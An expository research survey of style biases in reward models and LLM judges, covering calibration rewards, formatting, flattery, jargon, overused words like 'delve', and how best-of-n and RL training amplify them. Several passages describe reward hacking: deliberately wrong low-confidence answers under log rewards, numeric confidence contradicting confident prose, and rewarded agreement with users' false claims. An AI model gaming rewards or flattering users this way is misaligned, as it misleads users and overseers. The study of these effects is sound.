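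| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.88 / 11.0% | 0.84 / 11.9% | 0.80 / 10.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 0.07 / 91.1% | 0.03 / 89.8% | 0.03 / 90.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17 / 76.4% | 0.12 / 77.1% | 0.05 / 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 / 46.5% | 0.40 / 47.0% | 0.35 / 44.6% |
| Object counting | 0.51 / 49.1% | 0.48 / 50.5% | 0.44 / 50.9% |
| Professional knowledge | 0.41 / 50.5% | 0.38 / 50.2% | 0.33 / 48.0% |

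Both methods reduced calibration error on every test, with little change in accuracy. Overconfidence remained extreme on GSM8K, where the model trained with PPO-C was right about one time in ten, but its stated confidence was about 90%. Lower calibration error also didn't always make the stated confidence more informative. On CommonsenseQA, PPO-C cut the error by almost three quarters, but the chance that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one stayed at 58%, where 50% is no better than guessing. That chance often rose in other tests. On GSM8K, for example, PPO-M raised it from 50% to 57%. Scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell slightly, from 14.6 to 13.7 with PPO-C and to 14.1 with PPO-M.

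A weakness of PPO-C is that its adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, s. If an answer is likely to score even slightly above average, the policy maximises its expected reward by claiming complete confidence. The method also treats an above-average score as evidence that the answer is good, so if the reward model favours lists, adding a list could lead the policy to state higher confidence.

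A curved penalty solves the first problem, and an answer key solves the second. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a language model give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checked the answer and calculated

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A correct answer earns 1 point at full confidence and 0.75 at 50% confidence. A wrong one loses 0.25 points at 50% and a whole point at full confidence, so the reward follows the ordering that Fein and colleagues require and also fixes the amounts.

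If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward has a slope of 2(p − q) with respect to q, so it is highest when the model states a confidence of p. At q = p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be correct. A reward for correctness alone would have an expected value of p at any stated confidence, which is never less than 0, so it encourages guessing.

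Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from HotpotQA that required facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after training on correctness alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 69%, up from 50% with training on correctness alone. On six other datasets with new kinds of questions, calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 before any of this training.

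Some forms of the penalty can favor deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.30. The model could get close to 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating almost no confidence in it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and reports that it can arise on practical datasets. The paper also shows that the Brier penalty is safe only if it is weighted no more heavily than correctness.

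*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches the same formula, the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty, from a different starting point. It begins with thresholds for deciding when an answer is too risky to give, much like the one for the drug dose, and averages the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score for ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the idea to confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as in its answer.

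All of these rewards grade a number, not the wording of the answer. A policy could report a confidence of 0.3 in the required field and still write "The answer is 1954", which most readers would take as certain. If a reward model that penalises hedges also scores the prose, the policy has an incentive to do this. Most of these rewards also need a way to check the answer, which rules out much of what people ask an assistant. Tan and colleagues describe one extension to longer text, in which the model states a confidence for each sentence and earns a reward that depends on whether the sentence is factually correct. The result then depends again on how much the evaluator checking the sentences knows.

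## Stock openings, flattery, jargon and favourite words

Word choice can change an answer's score even when it doesn't affect how certain the answer sounds. A reward model may favour an opening such as "Sure!", a compliment to the user or a technical term where a plain one would do. "Delve" is the best-known word that language models overuse, but the evidence that preference training causes this is indirect.

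### Affirmative openings and exclamation marks

Starting an answer with "Sure" adds almost no information, so it is fairer to expect evaluators to be neutral about it than about lists. Few were neutral in the test by Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with an affirmative opening 88.75% of the time, while ArmoRM preferred it 28.5% of the time.

Some evaluators treated affirmative openings and exclamation marks in opposite ways, even though both might seem cheerful. Zephyr favoured exclamation marks but penalised affirmative openings, while FsfairX penalised exclamation marks and mildly favoured affirmative openings. A developer who tests a reward model for one of these habits therefore can't assume the result holds for the other.

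In the preference data that Zhang and colleagues counted, affirmative phrases appear about equally often in chosen and rejected answers. In UltraFeedback, which supplied Zephyr's training data, they are slightly more common in rejected answers, and that small difference may be enough to explain why Zephyr penalised them.

### Jargon, vagueness and flattery

Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate these three features with answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise:

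| Feature | Plainer version | Version with more of the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." | "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis through systolic/diastolic regulation…" |
| Vagueness | "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk." | "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." |
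| Flattery | A plain statement that research has found several health benefits | An assurance that the user is "absolutely right" to ask, followed by praise for the "insightful question" |

The four scalar reward models chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs on average. By the standard of neutrality, that is almost perfect. But people chose jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. If a model picked jargon 47.5% of the time without any regard to what people preferred, the expected disagreement would be

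0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + (1 − 0.475) × 0.209 ≈ 0.49

So on these pairs, the reward models' choices were no better a guide to people's choices than random picks would have been.

The rewriting instructions help to explain why people disliked the jargon. GPT-4o was instructed to address "a technically proficient audience", although the questions were ordinary single-sentence ones from Chatbot Arena. A doctor might have preferred some of the technical versions. The reward models' main fault may be failing to account for which readers want jargon, rather than favouring jargon itself.

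The reward models chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and again disagreed with the human majority on more than half. Three of the researchers judged these pairs themselves, because the questions were about language-processing research and required specialist knowledge. They agreed with one another more often than the judges did for any other feature, but they knew what the study was testing.

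Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may score well because they are harder to prove wrong, and labellers therefore penalise them less. Suppose an answer makes five specific claims, each with a 90% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A labeller who checks the claims will often find a mistake, but a vague claim such as "supports health" leaves almost nothing to check. A reward model trained on such labels could learn to penalise vague statements less.

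The researchers didn't test this explanation, and it fits poorly with a result from Wang and colleagues. In their tests, Skywork-V2-8B strongly favoured plausible false details, so at least one later reward model rewards specific claims even when they are false. The vague answers may instead have scored well because they covered more topics. The rewriting instructions called for an overview that "sounds comprehensive" and covers more aspects. In one example, the specific answer discusses a few developments in research on clarifying questions, while the vague one covers eight labelled topics, from "Data Utilization" to "Ongoing Challenges". A reward model that favours lists or broad coverage could prefer the vague answer without favouring vagueness itself.

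The scalar reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about half the time, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. Choosing at random would give about 50% disagreement, so the reward models were only slightly better than chance at predicting when people would welcome flattery. The LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version more often, about 75% to 85% of the time, though newer models may behave differently.

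People's judgments on 15 of the 100 flattery pairs ended in a tie or a three-way split, more than for any other feature. The prompts also expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and the rewriter could validate the user's view as well as adopt a warmer tone. The test therefore combines praise with agreement on matters of taste, where agreeing isn't necessarily an error. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on a different problem, agreement with false claims. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreement with the user about 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they otherwise got right.

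### Scoring every one-word answer

When answers are only one token long, researchers can score every possible answer instead of guessing which features to test. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, including word fragments, emojis and pieces of computer code, and sorted the tokens by score. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma. Scoring every two-token answer would take more than 65 billion scores for a Gemma-based model.

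The top answer for GRM-Gemma2-2B, the smallest of the ten, was "LOVE" in capitals, with 4.56 points. The lower-case "love" scored 4.34, so capital letters alone were worth about 0.2 points. "Miraculous" narrowly beat "miracle", although the question calls for a noun. Near the top was also "sonder", a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. The lowest-scoring tokens included slurs, profanities and words for violence. Another model from the same developer gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Both models also scored some neutral words for minority groups very low, perhaps because such words often occur in the rejected or unsafe answers in their training data. (The values expressed by the top-scoring words differ partly with the base model.)

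Christian and colleagues also found that common words tended to score higher. The link between frequency and score was statistically significant in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After the researchers adjusted for how positive or negative each word was, the number of models with a significant link fell to two for "best" and five for "greatest", but rose to eight for "worst".

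The researchers suggest that the reward models inherit their preference for common words from their base models, which learn to predict such words, and that this preference may contribute to the generic style of chat assistants. It can't explain the overuse of "delve", which is a rare word.

Noncommittal answers such as "depends" and refusals such as "impossible" scored well on questions about both the best and the worst thing ever. This resembles the result for vagueness, because an answer that fits opposite questions equally well gives little information about either.

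To study longer answers, the researchers used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that starts with a string of filler tokens and replaces them one at a time, using the gradient of the reward model's score to estimate which replacements would raise the score. With GRM-Gemma2-2B, it found "** LIFE." (the asterisks are the Markdown symbol for bold text), which scored 9.45, almost five points more than the best single token. A longer search produced an ungrammatical tribute to love that ended with "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68. When the question was about the worst thing ever, one high-scoring result began with "PHD HERE" and ended with "This famous response WINS!"

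These strings contain many of the features that other studies tested one at a time: bold markers, capitals, exclamation marks, friendliness and claims to expertise. But the search changes everything at once, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributes. The examples come from one small reward model, and its scores for them are less likely to be meaningful because they look nothing like its training data. A policy trained with a KL penalty, which keeps it close to its reference model, would be unlikely to write them.

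### "Delve" and other overused words

In 2024, readers of scientific papers noticed a sudden rise in words such as "delve", "intricate" and "realm", which ChatGPT also used unusually often. The linguist Tom Juzek and the philosopher Zina Ward considered several possible causes in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) and found that reinforcement learning from human feedback was a plausible one. They tested that explanation in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025).

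They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B: the Base model and the Instruct model, whose further training included DPO. They took 9,853 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical research, all from 2020 and therefore older than ChatGPT. Each model received the first half of every abstract and continued it, which produced over two million words per model. The researchers then counted how often each word occurred per million words:

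| Word | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact ratios are unreliable for the rarest words, because 0.6 per million represents only one or two occurrences in the Base model's text. Several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model stayed on the subject, so "radar" is probably an accident of the sample. But the overall pattern fits earlier complaints, since 28 of 32 words that other researchers had identified as overused by language models were on the list of words that Instruct used more than Base. Instruct's use of 814 words differed significantly from Base's, and it used 813 of them more often than the human authors did in the second halves of their abstracts.

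This comparison shows that some training step after the initial training increased the use of these words. It doesn't show that DPO was responsible, because the Instruct model also went through instruction tuning, safety training and training to use tools. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these other steps is known to cause word overuse, which makes preference training the most plausible cause but doesn't rule out the others.

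In the second step, the researchers tested whether people prefer text with more of these words. Llama Instruct wrote 500 short abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. To score each abstract, the researchers added up the percentage increases of its words between Base and Instruct and divided the sum by 1,000. For 30 sets of keywords, they paired a high-scoring abstract with a low-scoring one of about the same length. The high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7.

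The study recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire labellers there. It excluded 187 of them, mostly for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

This lead is highly significant in a chi-square test (p < 0.01), but the test treats all the ratings as independent, even though each participant gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. The z value they report, 33.2, tests whether the average preference differs from 0%, but the relevant comparison is with 50%. The same figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

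The result for "nuanced" also fits the hypothesis poorly. The word had the largest increase between Base and Instruct, but participants chose the high-scoring abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have started to notice and dislike the word. If so, a test in 2025 can't show what labellers liked before the words became notorious. For the same reason, the researchers had removed every abstract containing "delve" or any of 20 other well-known examples, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about "delve".

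A preference of 52.4% isn't too small to matter if it is real. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a bonus of ln(0.524 / 0.476), or about 0.1 points. Maximising the average reward minus β times the KL divergence multiplies an answer's odds against an otherwise equal one by

e^(bonus / β)

With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of the abstract with more overused words would rise 2.6-fold. With β = 0.01, they would rise almost 15,000-fold. Zhang and colleagues used β = 0.1 for DPO and β = 0.01 at the start of PPO. Real training stops well short of this theoretical optimum, but a slight preference can have a large effect when the penalty is weak.

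If labellers do prefer these words, the reason is unclear. They may skim unfamiliar text and take certain words as a sign of quality. Some commentators suggest the words are more common in the labellers' own varieties of English, but Juzek and Ward report that follow-up work has not supported this. Age could matter too, since labellers tend to be young and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots appeared.

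Juzek and Ward didn't score any of the abstracts with a reward model, so their study doesn't test one of the steps between labellers' taste and a model's vocabulary. OpenAI's goblin case shows that a reward signal can favour a particular word, but it doesn't show that any reward signal favoured "delve".

Studies of other languages add some indirect evidence. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compared model-written news text with human text and found 5,180 uses of "emphasize" in the English model text against 16 in the human text. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that the model was GPT-4.1 and that it overused a verb with a similar meaning in 24 of the 34 languages. The Korean study argues that this pattern would be expected if models acquire their favourite words from mostly English preference data. But pretraining data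 dominated by English could have a similar effect, and comparing a finished model's text with human text can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*Not X, but When* (2026) measured how often models at different stages of training use a stock Mandarin construction of the "not X, but Y" kind. Commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 in human text. The study also tested 12 open checkpoints from five model families, taken after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers or, in two families, after DPO. Ten of the 12 used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters. Pretraining and fine-tuning on examples therefore don't generally produce this habit, but these results don't show which part of the commercial models' training does.

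## How far the preferences agree across model families

Evaluators mostly agree about bold text but not about emojis. The table shows which preferences recur in nearly every evaluator, how much they vary in strength and whether they ever reverse. Percentages are win rates, where 50% is neutral. The rows on hedging and length give changes in accuracy instead.

| Feature | Recurs? | Range of sizes | Changes sign? |
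|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | In six of seven evaluators | 77.5% to 99.25% in those six | Only in Zephyr (37.5%) |
| Lists | In at least five of seven | 68.5% to 93.5% in those five | No clear case |
| Links | In six of seven | 58% to 87.25% in those six | Only in ArmoRM (27%) |
| Direct wording over hedges | In all five reward models | Hedging a correct answer costs 9.4 to 30.6 points | Only in AllenAI-Llama-8B, on one dataset |
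| Flattery | Only in LLM judges | About 50% in scalar models, 75% to 85% in LLM judges | Not on average |
| Emojis | No | 15% to 97.25% | Yes: three for, three against |
| Exclamation marks | No | 28.5% to 80.5% | Yes: four for, three against |
| Affirmative openings | No | 21% to 88.75% | Yes: three for, three against |
| Length | No | Padding a correct answer changes accuracy by −25 to +34.2 points | Yes: one older model for, four newer ones against |

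Jargon and vagueness are missing because Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over their four reward models, which could hide disagreement between them.

Whether a reward model favors longer answers also depends on the test. AllenAI-Llama-8B had the largest penalty for padding in mathematics, but Fein and colleagues found that its scores on RewardBench 2 tended to rise with length (a correlation of 0.37). Among 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.06). An apparent difference in length preference between two reward models may therefore reflect only a difference in how they were tested.

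### Comparing models that differ in one main respect

Any two reward models are likely to differ in training data, base model and size at once, so it is hard to say why their preferences differ. Fein and colleagues tested a few models that come closer to a controlled comparison. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but not a base model. AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B both build on Llama 3.1 8B but come from different developers. The numbers in each cell below are in the same order as the two models.

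| Main difference | Models | Effect of padding (points) | Loss from hedging (points) | Agrees with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pipeline | Skywork-Llama-8B, AllenAI-Llama-8B | −7.5, −25.0 | 27.1, 22.6 | 30.8%, 58.3% |
| Base model | Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B | −7.5, −13.9 | 27.1, 23.1 | 30.8%, 23.7% |
| Size | Skywork-Qwen-8B, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −13.9, −11.8 | 23.1, 30.6 | 23.7%, 43.1% |

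The training pipeline makes the largest difference for padding and agreement with the user, and model size makes the largest difference for hedging. This ranking is tentative because each row compares only one pair of models.

Experiments that change the data give firmer evidence that the labels matter. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test similar to Zhang and colleagues', with false labels favouring bold text in 0.7% of training pairs and lists in 1.4%. The resulting reward model chose bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%, compared with 83% and 80% in Zhang and colleagues' test.

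Reward models built on the same base model can have different preferences. ArmoRM and the pairwise model that Zhang and colleagues tested are both based on Llama 3 8B, but ArmoRM penalised links and the pairwise model strongly favoured them.

The type of evaluator may matter too. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, which both write out their judgements, favoured each of the six features in the neutrality test at least 75% of the time. The three scalar models all penalised exclamation marks, and none clearly favoured emojis. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges departed furthest from human choices on length and vagueness, and scalar models on jargon and vagueness. But these evaluators also learned from different data, so isolating the effect of type would require training a scalar model and a generative one from the same base on the same pairs.

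### What a reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model starts out as a language model and may keep some of that model's tendencies. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for these in ten leading open reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They used 54 versions of a question that asks for the best or worst thing in one word, and compared how each reward model ranked words from a psychological dictionary. Some of the words concern agency, meaning individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and others communion, meaning relationships ("love", "family").

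When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing. The effect was moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma models included five communion words and no agency words, while those in the Llama models included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Size could explain some of the difference, because three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion.

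To find the source, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that the language models themselves assign to these words. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same split. It appeared in their instruction-tuned versions and also in the pretrained versions, before any preference training. The researchers then compared the two instruction-tuned models over their whole shared vocabulary, giving each token the score

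½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. The difference in logarithms has the same form as the implicit reward in DPO. It treats Llama as if it were a version of Gemma trained towards some reward, and recovers that reward. The factor ½ (p + q) gives little weight to tokens that neither model would write. A word with a probability of 10% under Gemma and 40% under Llama scores 0.25 × ln 4, or about 0.35.

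For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap between the two words generally grew with model size.

The Markdown marker for bold text had the lowest score, so Gemma 2 2B was much more likely than Llama to begin its one-word answer in bold. This formatting difference between the two base models isn't a stable trait of the Gemma family. The marker's score was −0.506 for Gemma 2 2B, −0.007 for the 9-billion-parameter version and −0.001 for the 27-billion one, while the score for "Love" moved further from zero. The result also comes from a single question, and a reward model built on a base model that tends to write bold text won't necessarily score bold text higher.

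Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed at first, then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. With a second dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to remove most of it. The choice of dataset made little difference. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

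Two reward models by another team, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. The method used to train them is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, and may preserve its other tendencies too. The researchers' own models might also have kept more of the base than usual, because the researchers trained a small set of added weights and left the original ones fixed.

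These experiments concern value-laden words, not formatting. The same mechanism could affect style, since training puts little pressure on a tendency that doesn't help predict the labels. But many preference pairs differ in length or use of lists, while few depend on whether love matters more than freedom, so the data should override the base model's formatting preferences sooner than its preferences about values. Christian and colleagues seem to agree, writing that RLHF effectively addresses style and tone, though they don't test this.

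Inheritance is more plausible for features that preference data rarely contain. Emojis appear in at most 2% of answers in each of the four collections that Zhang and colleagues counted, which might help explain why evaluators disagree about them so much. Rarity can't fully explain why some evaluators favor a feature that others penalize, because exclamation marks are far more common and evaluators disagree about them too.

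One result suggests that a reward model can be sensitive to format without being built on a chat model. *SteerRM* (2026) includes an AllenAI reward model whose name indicates that it started from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B rather than the instruction-tuned version. On RM-Bench, this model chose the right answer in 85.5% of the Easy comparisons but only 51.0% of the Hard ones, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. The gap could come from its preference data or from pretraining.

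### Favouring the style of a particular language model

Fein and colleagues also measured whether reward models favour text that resembles the writing of one language model more than that of others. For a prompt x, an answer y and a language model m, they calculated

s_m(y | x) = (1 / number of bytes in y) × Σ log P_m(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the answer's t-th token and y_<t is everything before it. The more probable the answer is under model m, the higher this number. Dividing by bytes makes it comparable between models that split text into tokens differently. They then subtracted the median for the rest of a panel of ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models:

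Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over the other nine models p

Δs is high when an answer is unusually probable under model m in particular, and near zero for a cliché that every model predicts easily. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between Δs and each reward model's scores for 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 prompts from real users.

| Reward model | Mean absolute correlation | Highest | With its own base model | Lowest |
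|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 0.27 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.11 | −0.12 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.09 | 0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.06 | −0.12 (Llama-2-7B) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 (Qwen2.5-7B) | not in the panel | −0.23 (Gemma-2-9B) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.11 | 0.25 (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.19 | −0.21 (Llama-2-7B) |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 (Qwen2.5-7B) | −0.05 | −0.20 (Qwen2.5-0.5B) |

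The average correlations are small. Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variation in reward ranks associated with a model's style, which is about 1% for a correlation of 0.1 and 4% to 16% for correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. If reward and closeness to the model's style are both roughly normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen answers, the one closer to that style scores higher about 53% of the time at a correlation of 0.1 and about 63% of the time at 0.37.

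Even these figures may overstate the effect of style. The correlations pool answers to different prompts, while best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning depend on differences between answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues measured the effect of length both ways, the mean absolute correlation fell from 0.32 across prompts to 0.10 within them. Subtracting the panel's median also doesn't remove differences in subject matter. If Qwen2.5-7B is relatively good at predicting mathematics, for example, and mathematical answers tend to score well, the correlation will be positive without any preference for Qwen's phrasing. The result for Qwen2.5-7B holds for all five reward models, which could equally reflect a common stylistic bias or something useful in the answers.

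The other correlations differ more between reward models. Responses that resemble Llama-2-7B's tend to get higher scores from DeBERTa (0.16) and lower ones from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21). Reward models don't consistently favour the style of their own base model. Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores correlate more strongly with the style of Llama 3.1 8B (0.17) than with that of its own base (0.06).

According to Fein and colleagues, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models rank answers from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average. It also found that reinforcement learning can work significantly worse when the reward model and the policy come from different lineages, so the reward model with the best benchmark score may not be the best one for training a given policy.

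Fein and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to a model's style might explain part of this second finding. That seems doubtful if the sensitivity is purely superficial. Extra points for familiar phrasing would raise the policy's reward without improving its answers, yet Malik and colleagues found an effect on the trained policy's performance. Perhaps reward models not only score text from their own lineage more generously but also judge it more accurately, which would help training.

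### Whether an ensemble cancels stylistic errors

If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should cancel some of the errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested such combinations, called ensembles, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

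On ordinary test data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the middle size, their accuracy on conversations with an assistant averaged 68.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about the best of 16 answers more than half the time, for both conversations and summaries of Reddit posts. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more, and they overrated each other's chosen answers. Larger models didn't remove this gap. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, because the policy adapted to the reward model that trained it and began to write answers unlike the preference data.

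Changing only the random seed produced these differences, so when two reward models from different families disagree about emojis, part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Estimating how much requires comparing several training runs from each family.

Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the result when the scores differ. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs outperformed those whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed, and both outperformed single models. Neither kind removed errors that all the members shared. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats, and summarisers trained for quality became too wordy. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't address the user's message.

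Suppose five reward models all score a plain answer at 0. They score a version with a list at 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, and a version with an emoji at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

| Combined score | List | Emoji |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | 0 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.54 | −0.71 |

None of the methods does much to reduce the shared preference for lists. The members disagree about emojis but are neutral on average. Taking the mean or median cancels out this disagreement, but subtracting the standard deviation penalizes emojis.

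The seven evaluators that Zhang and colleagues tested follow a similar pattern, with an average win rate of 54% for emojis and 85% for bold text. An ensemble drawn from different families is least able to remove the preferences that recur across them, so it might be nearly neutral about emojis but still favour bold text.

### Model size, other languages and newer judges

The evidence on model size is mixed. On RM-Bench, INF-ORM was almost as sensitive to style as the much smaller GRM. The larger of the two Skywork-Qwen models penalised hedges less and agreed less often with users' wrong answers, but penalised padding slightly more. Christian and colleagues found that the difference in values between Llama and Gemma grew with size. Greater size seems to help most with recognising correct answers, and there is little sign that it makes a reward model neutral about form.

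Bharadwaj and colleagues studied four reward models trained on the same version of the Skywork data, two built on Gemma (2 and 27 billion parameters) and two on Llama (3 and 8 billion). Separate results for each model would show whether base model or size changes the preference for jargon or vagueness, but the main results give only the average across all four.

There is much less evidence from languages other than English. Bharadwaj and colleagues used only English questions and recruited their paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where users compare anonymous answers from two language models. By February 2026, the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French. The paper warns that voters may favour answers that are longer, sound more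 confident or contain more emojis, but it doesn't measure any of these effects.

Their published votes would allow a regression like the one LMSYS used, which could show whether French speakers reward lists and length as much as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The regression would describe only the voters, so researchers would also need French counterfactual pairs to test the reward models. A reward model trained mostly on English data might apply its preferences to French unchanged, or it might score French text less reliably.

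Results for LLM judges may go out of date quickly, and the three judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025. A result for one judge also doesn't reliably predict the result for another, since the five judges in *Judging the Judges* differed widely in their preference for Markdown.

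## How the preferences reach an assistant's writing

A reward model's scores affect users only when developers keep an assistant's highest-scoring answers or train it to write more like them. Either method can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the assistant uses lists. But assistants also pick up habits from example answers, other models' text and written instructions, so a habit in an assistant's prose doesn't prove that a reward model caused it. The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward model.

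### How selection and training enlarge a preference

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers contain a list, and that a reward model's bonus for lists outweighs any difference in quality. Best-of-n sampling then returns an answer with a list whenever at least one of the n answers has one. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.2)^n

which is 59% for n = 4 and 97% for n = 16.

The formula assumes that the policy writes the n answers independently, that the 20% applies to every prompt and that the bonus always decides the result. The effect is weaker if either of the last two assumptions fails. If the policy uses lists 40% of the time on half the prompts and never on the other half, the average is still 20%, but best-of-n can't return lists more than 50% of the time, however large n is. If instead the rest of the score is normally distributed across answers and the bonus is half its standard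 deviation, best-of-4 returns a list 29% of the time and best-of-16 37%.

Zhang and colleagues measured an effect closer to these milder cases. They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-it, an open chat model that already used a lot of formatting, and ranked them with a reward model they had deliberately biased towards bold text and lists. As the number of candidates grew, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. If answers with lists had always ranked first and every prompt had been equally likely to produce one, choosing from four candidates would have raised the share with lists from 57% to 97%.

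Training can go further, because it changes the policy itself. Suppose that training can only change p, the share of answers with lists, which starts at p₀. With a list bonus b and a penalty β on drift from the starting policy, the quantity to maximise is

pb − β [p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀))]

Setting the slope to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(b/β)

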